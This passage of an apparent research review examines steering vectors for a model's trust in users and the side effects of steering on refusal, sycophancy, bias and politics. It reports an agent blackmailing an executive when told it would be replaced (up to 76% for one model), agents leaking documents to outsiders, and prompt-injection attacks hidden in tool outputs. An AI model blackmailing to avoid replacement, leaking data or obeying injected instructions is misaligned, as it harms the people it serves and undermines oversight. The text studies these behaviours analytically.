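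Lasnier and colleagues trained their vectors with BiPO, the preference method described earlier, on 1,800 of the conversations. They learned one vector per layer, training all of a model's vectors together. One set acts on the user's last message and another on the assistant's reply. In early runs, the preference loss sometimes improved while both replies became less likely, so for most models they added a term that rewards raising the trusting reply's probability.

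On the other 200 conversations, steering towards trust made the replies more trusting, and steering away made them less so. The effect grew steadily with steering strength in six models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. A language model judged which of two replies was more trusting, and it agreed with people on 78% of 60 samples. That level of agreement is adequate for detecting a large shift, but the judge could also have responded to features that accompany trust, such as fewer warnings.

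The researchers then tested the user-message vectors on AI agents, adding them to every user message and tool output. Tool outputs are text the agent receives from sources such as websites, emails and files. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks and matching benign ones. AgentDojo gives it a benign task but hides a malicious instruction in a tool output, an attack known as prompt injection. Each cell in the table shows the results with trust lowered most, without steering, and with trust raised most.

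| Model | Harmful tasks refused (%) | Score on benign tasks (%) | Successful prompt injections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.9 / 51.1 / 42.0 | 54.0 / 68.6 / 69.9 | 1.1 / 14.3 / 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 / 35.4 / 33.7 | 70.3 / 74.8 / 77.4 | 7.1 / 33.6 / 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 / 8.1 / 3.4 | 46.3 / 48.7 / 50.0 | 0.3 / 2.2 / 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.1 / 44.9 / 6.1 | 35.0 / 44.8 / 47.7 | 1.6 / 6.0 / 5.1 |
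| OLMo-3-7B | 55.1 / 61.0 / 46.6 | 7.2 / 30.3 / 37.9 | 0.1 / 0.9 / 3.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.9 / 51.3 / 39.2 | 23.9 / 41.7 / 48.5 | 2.2 / 11.4 / 17.8 |

Raising trust reduced refusals of harmful tasks in every model, but by different amounts. In Llama-3.1-70B, the refusal rate fell from 70% at the lowest level of trust to 6% at the highest. In Qwen3.5-27B, it changed by only 4 percentage points. The link between trust and compliance may therefore be much stronger in some models than in others.

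Lowering trust reduced successful prompt injections in all six models, though some of this reduction came with a loss of ability. In OLMo-3-7B, the strongest setting reduced the score on harmful tasks by 80%, from 8.4 to 1.7. It also reduced the score on benign tasks by 76%, and the model did not refuse more often, so most of the apparent gain in safety could be a loss of competence. At a milder setting, most models became safer with little reduction in their benign scores.

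The best evidence that the vectors affect trust comes from applying them to different parts of the input. Lasnier and colleagues protected the agent from prompt injections only when they lowered trust in the tool outputs that contained the malicious instructions. When they lowered trust only in the user's messages, injections did not become less successful, and in Qwen3.5-9B their success rate rose from 14.3% to 21.2%. A vector for general caution or refusal should have helped in both places. The agent also did its benign tasks about equally well whether or not the tool outputs were steered. Because it needed those outputs for the tasks, the vector did not simply make it ignore the text it was added to.

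The blackmail results are harder to explain. In this test, an agent reads emails revealing that the company is about to replace or restrict it, and has the chance to blackmail an executive. Lasnier and colleagues report that raising trust made agents more likely to leak documents when an outsider asked for them, but not more likely to blackmail anyone, which nobody requests. They conclude that trust mainly affects whether models act on what others ask. But in three versions of the blackmail scenario, lowering trust reduced blackmail by Qwen3.5-27B from 76% to 8% or less. The model may have distrusted the emails themselves, or the vector may also make it more cautious in general.

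### Does "both replies help" mean that both comply?

Both replies in a pair help the user, but they don't always do everything the user asked. In one published example, a user wants a reference letter for a young person they mentored and asks that it mention how honestly he handled the group's seed funding. The trusting reply offers to praise his leadership and integrity with the money. The distrusting reply offers a letter about his gardening skills and experience with the funds, but leaves out his honesty.

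In another example, a user asks the assistant to book a crew for the 15th. The trusting reply confirms the booking, while the distrusting reply only makes a tentative booking and asks the user to check that the park is open. Both replies comply if compliance means not refusing, but the trusting reply complies more if it means doing exactly what the user asked.

This difference is partly unavoidable, because a model that doubts a claim has to do something differently. Some pairs limit the difference better than others. The bolt example gives the figure of 18 in both replies. Researchers could rate how fully each reply meets the request and keep only pairs with equal ratings. If vectors trained on those pairs still reduced refusals, a remaining difference in compliance would be a less likely explanation.

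### Why nearly orthogonal vectors do not settle it

Lasnier and colleagues compared their trust vectors with directions for refusal and sycophancy in three of the models. The cosines, averaged over layers, were all within 0.02 of zero, and no single layer's cosine exceeded 0.11. They conclude that trust differs from both, but this result alone is weak evidence because almost any two directions in a large model are nearly orthogonal.

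Their own results give a more specific reason for doubt. The vectors for the user's message and those for the assistant's reply were trained on the same conversations with the same objective, and both control how trusting the replies are. Yet the cosine between them ranged from −0.06 to 0.17 across the six models. If a cosine near zero showed that two vectors represent different concepts, at least one of these would not represent trust.

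The trust vector for the user's message could change how the model judges the user, while the trust vector for the reply could just add or remove cautious wording. Lasnier and colleagues accept that steering the reply shows only an effect on what the model writes. But we can't treat low cosines as evidence that trust and refusal are separate and then ignore the low cosines between the two trust vectors.

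For refusal and sycophancy, the researchers calculated a cosine at each layer and averaged the results, whereas for the two kinds of trust vector they averaged the vectors over layers first, which could hide agreement at particular layers. Trust vectors for Qwen3.5-9B agreed much better when only the language of the training data differed, with cosines of 0.56 to 0.64 across English, Chinese, Spanish and French versions. The position at which a vector acts can therefore affect its direction more than the language of the data does.

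Nearly orthogonal directions can have similar effects, so Lasnier and colleagues also steered with the refusal and sycophancy directions. Neither reproduced the effects of trust steering, but the refusal direction was a poor comparison. It reduced harmful behaviour whether they added or subtracted it, and at the strongest settings it cut Qwen3.5-9B's score on benign tasks from 68.6% to 27.4% with one sign and 4.8% with the other. A model that can no longer do benign tasks will also fail at harmful ones, so this experiment can't show what a real change in refusal would have done.

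The sycophancy direction, by contrast, changed most scores by less than 5 points. Sycophancy may have little to do with these tasks, or the vector may have been too weak. The researchers added both comparison directions at a single layer, but the trust vectors at every layer. A trust vector trained for one layer reduced Qwen3.5-9B's misaligned actions from 21.0% to 14.7%, while the full set reduced them to 1.7%. Part of trust's advantage over sycophancy may therefore come from steering more layers.

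### Does trust feed compliance, or does the vector contain both?

If a model uses a separate concept of trust to decide whether to comply, then changing its view of the user should change whether it refuses the same request. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with beliefs about the user's intent.

They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, such as whether the user's intent was benign. They then trained two linear maps, A and B. The map A compresses the activation from the conversation into a short vector v, and B writes that vector into a second copy of the model that has not seen the conversation:

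v = A h(conversation)
h′ = h(question) + B v

Training adjusts A and B until the second copy gives the same answers about the user as the first. Because v is the second copy's only source of information about the conversation, it has to contain the model's assessment of the user. The researchers could then change one part of that assessment by adding the difference between the average values of v for two groups, such as users the model classified as benign and those it classified as adversarial.

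Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. When Holmov and colleagues steered its representation of the user's intent towards benign, it refused 62%. Steering with random vectors of the same size, or changing the model's representation of the user's gender, reduced refusals to 87%. About 25 points of the 36-point drop are therefore specific to intent. Stronger steering did not eliminate refusals, which suggests that the request itself still affects whether the model refuses.

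We would expect this if trust contributes to compliance, at least for the benevolence part of trust. But the vector may not isolate intent. Across the attributes tested in Llama, steering one belief changed the model's answer about that attribute in 78% of cases and its answers about the others in 37%. The directions for benign intent, a friendly style, tolerance of the AI's mistakes and the user's own trust in AI were also nearly parallel, with an average cosine of 0.91.

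Holmov and colleagues take this to mean that models place users on a single axis, but the training data could also explain the result. About 27,000 of their conversations were ordinary chats and 31,000 were adversarial prompts. These two groups probably differ in intent, style and tolerance together. The mean differences could then be nearly parallel even if the model represents each attribute separately, as in the earlier example of two concepts that usually occur together.

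Their results also cast doubt on trust vectors extracted from scripted conversations. Probes trained on openly stated facts about users, such as "I don't really trust AI answers", scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar statements. The same probes scored only 0.39 to 0.43 on beliefs that the models had formed in natural conversations, where guessing gives about 0.34. Both the forum study and TrustMI used synthetic conversations, so their vectors may not match the trust that models develop in real ones.

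Researchers also need to know how trust affects refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) studied a similar question about a direction for a compliant persona, which concerns the model's own character rather than its view of the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, this direction had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, but adding it reduced refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%. That drop overstates the rise in compliance, because 56% of the steered replies were incoherent or otherwise unusable and only 42% complied.

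Zhong and Li then removed the persona direction while still steering with it. Refusals returned to 96.8%, whereas removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. This looks like strong evidence that the persona direction controls refusal, but they removed it at the same layer where they had added it. If v̂ is the persona direction scaled to length 1, the result is

(h + αv̂) − v̂v̂ᵀ(h + αv̂) = h − v̂v̂ᵀh

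The steering term cancels, so the model behaves as if it had not been steered. Removing the direction at later layers is more informative, because the layers in between could already have used it. Refusals then returned to 85.9% at one later layer and 49.8% at another. The effect therefore depends on the persona direction for some layers after the steering and then spreads to other directions.

In another condition, Zhong and Li added the refusal direction back while steering with the persona. Refusals recovered to as much as 65.5% or hardly at all, depending on where they added it. Combining two interventions this way can show whether one concept acts through another, which steering with each separately cannot show. Nobody has reported such a test for trust and compliance.

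### An experiment that would decide

Such an experiment needs a crossed design, with all four combinations of trust and compliance, and neither trust study has one. The forum study lacks only cases where the assistant distrusts the user but helps anyway. TrustMI has no refusals, because the assistant always helps, whether or not it trusts the user.

Researchers could vary trust by changing the evidence about the user, and vary compliance independently by changing rules unrelated to the user. In the shelf example, the user's earlier measurements would turn out right or wrong, and the shop would either allow questions about shelves or limit the assistant to paint. The model under test should write its own replies, and researchers should keep only conversations where it behaves as intended. This avoids the weakness of the forum study, in which the replies were scripted refusals but the model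 might have helped if it had written them itself.

They would then extract both vectors from these conversations, using the same method and token positions, and check that the trust direction is the same in replies that help and replies that refuse.

Next, researchers would steer with each vector on new requests and fill in a cross-effect matrix for reliance and compliance. Measuring reliance only in helpful replies would bias the result, because steering also changes which requests the model helps with. To avoid this, they could follow every reply, including refusals, by asking the model for a calculation that depends on the user's claim and checking whether it uses the user's figure.

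Harmful requests should form a separate group. Kumar and colleagues used the OpenSafeIntent dataset for these. It contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of each task, which helps separate the user's intent from the topic.

The decisive step is to remove one direction while steering with the other. Suppose the results for trust are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Intervention | Accepts the user's claim | Complies |
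|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| Add trust | 70% | 75% |
| Remove compliance | 40% | 35% |
| Add trust and remove compliance | 69% | 38% |

Adding the trust direction raises the compliance rate by 25 points when the compliance direction is left in place, but by only 3 points (from 35% to 38%) when it is removed. The effect on accepting claims hardly changes (30 points before removal and 29 after). The baseline after removal is the third row, which has no trust steering, because removing the compliance direction lowers the compliance rate by itself.

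These numbers would show that trust affects compliance through the compliance direction, but not whether the trust vector contained some compliance from the start. To find out, researchers can remove the compliance component only at the layer where they add trust, and in a separate run remove it only in later layers. The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Adding trust changes | Adding compliance changes | Adding trust changes, with compliance removed at the same layer | Adding trust changes, with compliance removed in later layers |
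|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate and unconnected | Trust | Compliance | Trust | Trust |
| Trust feeds compliance | Both | Compliance | Both | Trust |
| The trust vector contains compliance | Both | Compliance | Trust | Trust |
| One shared concept | Both | Both | Neither | Neither |

Existing studies mostly report the first of these results, which rules out only the first explanation. The predictions are also simplified, since the two concepts could partly overlap, or making a model more compliant could make it more trusting. If compliance has several directions, as refusal does, researchers would have to remove all of them. Otherwise, an effect that passes through a remaining direction would look independent of compliance. Researchers should also repeat the test with compliance added and trust removed, and compare every result with the effect of random vectors of the same length.

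It would also help to build separate vectors for ability, benevolence and integrity, which Lasnier and colleagues trained together. If a model uses trust to decide whether to comply, the kind of trust should matter. Believing that a user measures carefully should make the model rely on the user's measurement of the alcove, but should not make it much more willing to help with a harmful request. Believing that the user means well should make it more willing to help, but should have little effect on whether it relies on the measurement. If all three vectors reduced refusals equally, they would more likely reflect a general tendency to comply or to see users favourably.

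## How far do interventions spill over, and can entangled directions be pulled apart?

A trust vector that does not change a model's compliance might still change its honesty, politics or tone, and a researcher who tests only trust and compliance would not notice. Tests on larger sets of concepts suggest that such side effects are common, even between concepts that look well separated inside the model.

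### Four known concepts, steered one at a time

To measure the side effects of interventions, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 382,000 sentences from a grammar that sets four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also correlate two concepts, for instance by adding more positive sentences about science. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The language models were not trained on these sentences, so a correlation in the data could affect only the extracted features.

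The features looked well separated. Most helped to predict only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from them almost perfectly. Their main weakness was that each concept was spread over many features, often about ten. Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering might change the intended concept too little, but they did not expect it to change other concepts much.

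The four concepts have 11 possible values in total, such as past tense or negative sentiment. For each value, the researchers took the feature that correlated with it most and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used a probe on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of all 11 values changed, and plotted the cross-effect matrix as a heatmap. If the concepts were separate, the diagonal would show large increases. Values of the same concept would lower one another, since a sentence that becomes more positive becomes less negative, and all other entries would be near zero. The diagonal did show large increases, but steering also changed many unrelated concepts.

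The researchers summarised each row of the matrix with a selectivity score, for which higher is better:

selectivity = |change in the target value| / sum of |changes in the values of the other concepts|

The table shows the average score when the correlation between positive sentiment and science was 0.1 or 0.9.

| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
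|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the basic type) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K (keeps only the strongest features) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift (trained on differences between activations) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.29 means the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. That total covers seven to nine values, so the average side effect is less than half the size of the intended one. A shift from past to present tense also counts twice, once for each value. For both reasons, the spillover is milder than it looks from the scores, though still substantial.

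Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased selectivity in four of the six comparisons and reduced it in two. This suggests that the side effects don't come mainly from correlated examples. If they did, selectivity should have fallen in all six. Detection was more sensitive to the correlation, and the probes' scores began to decline once the correlation passed 0.5. The choice of feature does not explain the side effects either. Choosing features by their influence on the final probe gave steering larger effects but made it slightly less selective.

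They also steered with two features at once, and the sum of the two separate effects predicted the combined effect almost perfectly (R² of 0.98 to 1.00). The features therefore did not interact, even though each changed several concepts.

If the effects of vectors add up, a researcher can cancel a side effect with a second vector. Suppose a trust vector raises trust by 10 points and compliance by 6, while a compliance vector raises trust by 2 and compliance by 8. Adding the trust vector and subtracting 0.75 of the compliance vector raises trust by 8.5 points and leaves compliance unchanged. The researcher would still have to test the combination, because Hewitt built vectors whose sum has an effect unrelated to the effect of either vector alone.

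### Side effects on safety behaviours

That experiment used artificial sentences and measured the effects with a probe. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested the answers of three chat models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) using five steering methods, three based on mean differences and two on principal components. Each method had five targets: reducing refusal, two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and inventing facts) and two kinds of bias (stereotyped answers and agreement with toxic statements). The researchers then measured everything else covered by 18 datasets, including sycophancy, reasoning, common misconceptions, moral judgement and political views.

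| Target | Effect on the target | Reported side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | The largest of the three | More sycophancy and more attempts to keep the user talking. Moral judgement worsened by up to 26%. Agreement with toxic statements rose sharply in Llama but hardly changed in Qwen. |
| Less hallucination | Inconsistent across models and methods | Political views shifted by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. |
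| Less bias | Less than 20% of the possible improvement | Hallucination changed unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. In Qwen, reducing stereotyped answers could increase agreement with toxic statements. |

Earlier work on refusal had looked for side effects mainly on TruthfulQA. Siu and colleagues found that suppressing refusal changed everything they measured except performance on graduate-level science questions.

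Across all targets, the largest side effects were on social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and on moral and political judgements. These exceeded 10% on average in Llama and were about 5% in the other two models, while reasoning changed by less than 2%. The worst single result was a 76% deterioration in a social behaviour. These averages are root mean squares:

side effect = √(mean of the squared changes on all other datasets)

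Squaring removes the sign of each change, so random variation adds to the total instead of cancelling out. Each social behaviour had only about 110 test prompts, while the two main reasoning tests had about 450 and 500. Part of the difference between social behaviours and reasoning may therefore be noise, although noise cannot explain a change of 76%.

The researchers also divide the improvement in the target by the side effect, and some bias vectors score above 7. These scores look better than they are because improvement is measured as a share of the maximum possible gain, while side effects are measured in percentage points. Suppose a model already gives unbiased answers 80% of the time and steering raises this to 82%. The model has gained 2 of a possible 20 points, which counts as a 10% improvement. A score of 7 would then mean side effects of about 1.4 points, not much less than the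 2 points gained.

### Are 1,036 concepts 1,036 directions?

One possible cause of side effects is that related concepts have almost the same direction. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found that the vector for warmth versus coldness had a cosine of 0.94 with empathy versus indifference, 0.89 with emotional availability versus withdrawal, and 0.85 with care versus harm. The warmth vector's median cosine with the other 1,035 vectors was only 0.16. The cosines fell gradually from the nearest neighbours to the rest, with no gap separating a distinct group.

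To check that neighbours were more than repeated estimates of one direction, the researchers split each concept's stories in half and built a vector from each half. The distance between these two vectors shows how much of a difference could come from the choice of stories alone. They measured distances by the sine of the angle:

sine = √(1 − cosine²)

The warmth and empathy vectors have a cosine of 0.943, so the sine of the angle between them is √(1 − 0.943²) ≈ 0.33. Two half-sample vectors for the same concept typically have a cosine of about 0.994, which gives a sine of 0.11. By this measure, warmth and empathy are about three times as far apart as two estimates of one concept. After correcting for the smaller samples, the researchers found that this ratio was above 2.4 for every concept and its nearest neighbour in all three models.

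The vectors are distinguishable, but this doesn't make the concepts separable. At the steered layer, adding the warmth vector raises the empathy reading 94% as much as adding an empathy vector of the same length would. Scherbakov and colleagues did not test how steering one concept affects its neighbours.

The vectors also share six broad directions, which account for about two thirds of a typical vector's squared length. The most important one separates good from bad. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for earning versus breaking trust has a cosine of 0.90 with it, so about 81% of that vector's squared length is general approval or disapproval. The same could be true of a vector for trust in the user, a suspicion raised in the forum study.

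To check this interpretation, the researchers built a separate direction from five-star and one-star product reviews. In Qwen3-8B, this direction had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average of all the concept vectors, which is far more than expected by chance but leaves most of the average vector unexplained. Concepts also had very similar neighbours in all three models (median rank correlation 0.987), but all the vectors came from the same stories, which may explain some of the similarity.

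### Better contrast data

The most direct remedy is to remove the unwanted difference from the examples, as Scherbakov and colleagues did with their matched stories. Even matched stories must differ in the words that express the concept, and word frequencies alone separated the two sides of a typical pair with an AUROC of 0.986. To see how much the vectors depended on such words, the researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words in each of ten pairs with neutral nouns such as "place". Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals, but one fell to 0.78.

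Matching also fails to remove concepts that consistently accompany the target. Warm characters in stories are usually good and cold ones bad, so the warmth vector will include some goodness however carefully the settings are matched. A crossed design would add warm characters who do harm, such as smothering relatives, and cold ones who do good, such as detached surgeons who save lives.

Better data may still not be enough. In the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, features from almost uncorrelated data had side effects too.

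### Projecting out rival directions

A researcher can also remove the rival concept's direction from the vector afterwards. This risks reversing the side effect, and it leaves little of the vector when the two directions are close. Projecting empathy out of warmth leaves a vector a third as long. Scaling it back to its original length also triples the estimation error, so an error equal to 10% of the original vector becomes about 30% of the new one. Vectors built from a few dozen examples are much noisier and might be unusable after this.

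Isolating a concept direction gets harder as the number of related directions grows. In *RepIt*, Siu, Henry and colleagues (2025) isolated the part of a refusal vector specific to one category of request, and could change refusals in that category while refusals elsewhere stayed close to normal. They warn that projecting out every related direction could also remove most of the target concept, because the directions overlap so much.

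### Penalties and conditions on steering

Researchers who train a vector on the model's outputs can add a penalty like Hewitt's, but apply it to the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. *SteeringSafety* uses the same idea to filter existing vectors. By default, it rejects any combination of layer and strength at which steering changes the model's next-word predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled.

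The filter checks only the first word of the reply, so a vector could pass and still make the rest of the reply more flattering. This may be why side effects on social behaviours remained. A training penalty also limits side effects only on the outputs it covers. If it covers ordinary instructions but no questions about politics, training could still produce a vector that shifts the model's political views.

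Another way to limit side effects is to steer only when a prompt resembles the kind the vector is meant for. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to the level of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added few side effects. It worked poorly for bias, because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary instructions, so the method steered the model when it should not have. Even where this method works, it doesn't separate the concepts, because the vector is as entangled as before on the prompts where it is applied.

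### A shared direction plus residuals for each context

The remedies so far look for one vector that works everywhere, although a concept may have partly different directions in different contexts. CARE, the method in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, allows for this by combining the shared and context-specific directions described earlier to predict whether the concept is present:

p = σ(w₀·h + w_z·h + b)

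Training fits the shared direction w₀ and the residual w_z for each context z together, so neither has to be correct before the other is fitted. An optional penalty discourages the shared direction from working better in some contexts than in others.

One test concerned whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The two contexts were simple phrases, such as "The grandfather", and phrases with a relative clause, such as "The grandfather that the father visits". In the training data, 95% of the singular subjects were in simple phrases and 95% of the plural ones had a relative clause, so a probe could score well just by detecting the clause. The researchers then tested the directions with this pattern intact, absent or reversed. The table shows the accuracy at one layer of GPT-2.

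| Method | Same pattern | No pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| Shared direction first, orthogonal residuals afterwards | 93.4% | 52.7% | 11.0% |
| CARE, shared direction only | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| CARE, shared direction and residual | 99.7% | 92.0% | 85.9% |

The third method has the same two parts as CARE but learns the shared direction by itself. That direction absorbed the clause, and making the residuals orthogonal to it afterwards could not correct this.

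Across three tasks and several models, a version of CARE was the most accurate in 28 of 30 settings, but the gains were uneven. In Gemma-2B, the shared direction was still 68.5% accurate when the pattern was reversed, but adding the residual lowered this to 12.8%, so the residual had captured the context instead of the concept. In Qwen2.5-7B, on the harder task of recognising harmful requests, even the shared direction was at about chance level after the reversal.

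The steering results were weaker. CARE had the strongest effect in 19 of the 30 settings, and the mean difference in the other 11. In the GPT-2 example with the reversed pattern, steering succeeded if the ratio of the original verb form's probability to the opposite form's fell below 1. Only the mean difference, which had the worst readings of the three methods, succeeded, with a ratio of 0.31. The ratio was 3.71 for CARE with the residual and 11.2 for the shared direction alone.

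The main comparisons also leave out a simple alternative, which is to compute the mean difference separately within each context and average the two results. This was possible because 5% of the training examples broke the pattern, so the data contained all four combinations. It would also have removed the influence of the clause.

CARE does provide a useful test of whether a concept has one direction or several. The researchers replace the residual for each example with the one from another context and measure the loss in accuracy:

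swap cost = accuracy with the correct residual − accuracy with the swapped residual

In artificial data, the swap cost was close to zero when one shared direction carried the whole concept, and large when each context had its own direction. For trust, the contexts could be replies that help and replies that refuse. A low swap cost would suggest that trust has the same direction in both.

### When the model itself links two concepts

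All these remedies assume that the side effect comes from a badly estimated vector. If the model's compliance depends on trust, steering with even a perfect trust vector will raise compliance, and better data or methods should not prevent this.

Suppose each activation has one entry for trust and one for compliance, and one layer of the model adds half the trust reading to compliance:

compliance(after) = compliance(before) + 0.5 × trust

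The table shows how much each trust vector changes compliance in a model with and without this layer. In the last column, the researcher adds the vector only after the layer has run.

| Trust vector | Does the model compute compliance from trust? | Compliance before the layer | Compliance after the layer | Compliance if steering starts after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
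| (1, 0.5) | No | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| (1, 0.5) | Yes | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| (1, −0.5) | Yes | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The clean vector in the first row and the contaminated one in the second have the same final effect, so we cannot distinguish them from the model's answers alone. We can distinguish them by the reading before the layer, or by starting the steering later, which removes the effect of a real dependence but not the effect of contamination.

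The vector (1, −0.5) would look best in a cross-effect matrix because it raises trust and leaves the final compliance unchanged. Its negative compliance component cancels the increase in compliance that the model would normally compute from higher trust. Cancelling the side effect with a second vector, or training with a penalty on compliance, can produce the same result. A developer who only wants to control the model may want this, but it is misleading as evidence of how the model would behave if it trusted the user more.

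In a real model, researchers don't know in advance which layer makes compliance depend on trust. To find it, they can add the trust vector at an early layer, record the compliance reading at every later layer and see where it starts to rise. They can then add the vector just before and just after that point, scaled to change trust by the same amount, and compare the effects on the model's replies. If they compute a new trust vector from layers after that point, they should use a crossed design, because an ordinary mean difference there also includes the compliance that the model has derived from trust.

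A third concept can still confound the comparison. If the trust vector contains some warmth, and a later layer computes compliance from warmth, compliance will rise late, just as it would if it depended on trust. Building several trust vectors from different kinds of examples would help detect this. If trust itself raises compliance, all the vectors should raise it by a similar amount for the same increase in trust, but if warmth is responsible, the amount should vary with how much warmth each vector contains.

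Existing results offer two partial versions of these tests. In *SteeringSafety*, two methods made Llama invent fewer facts, but one also reduced contradictions of a supplied text while the other increased them. These opposite side effects cannot both be an unavoidable result of inventing fewer facts, although the methods also differed in which tokens they steered. *SteeringSafety* suggests superposition as the cause of the side effects but says its data cannot establish this.

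The other comes from the sparse shift autoencoders that Mueller and colleagues used. These worked on the model's final layer, where the probe also measured the effects, so no later layer could have created a dependence. Their average selectivity was still only 0.29 to 0.50, so the features themselves overlapped with what the probe detected as other concepts. The ReLU and Top-K autoencoders steered in the middle of the model, so their side effects could have come from the features, the later layers or both.
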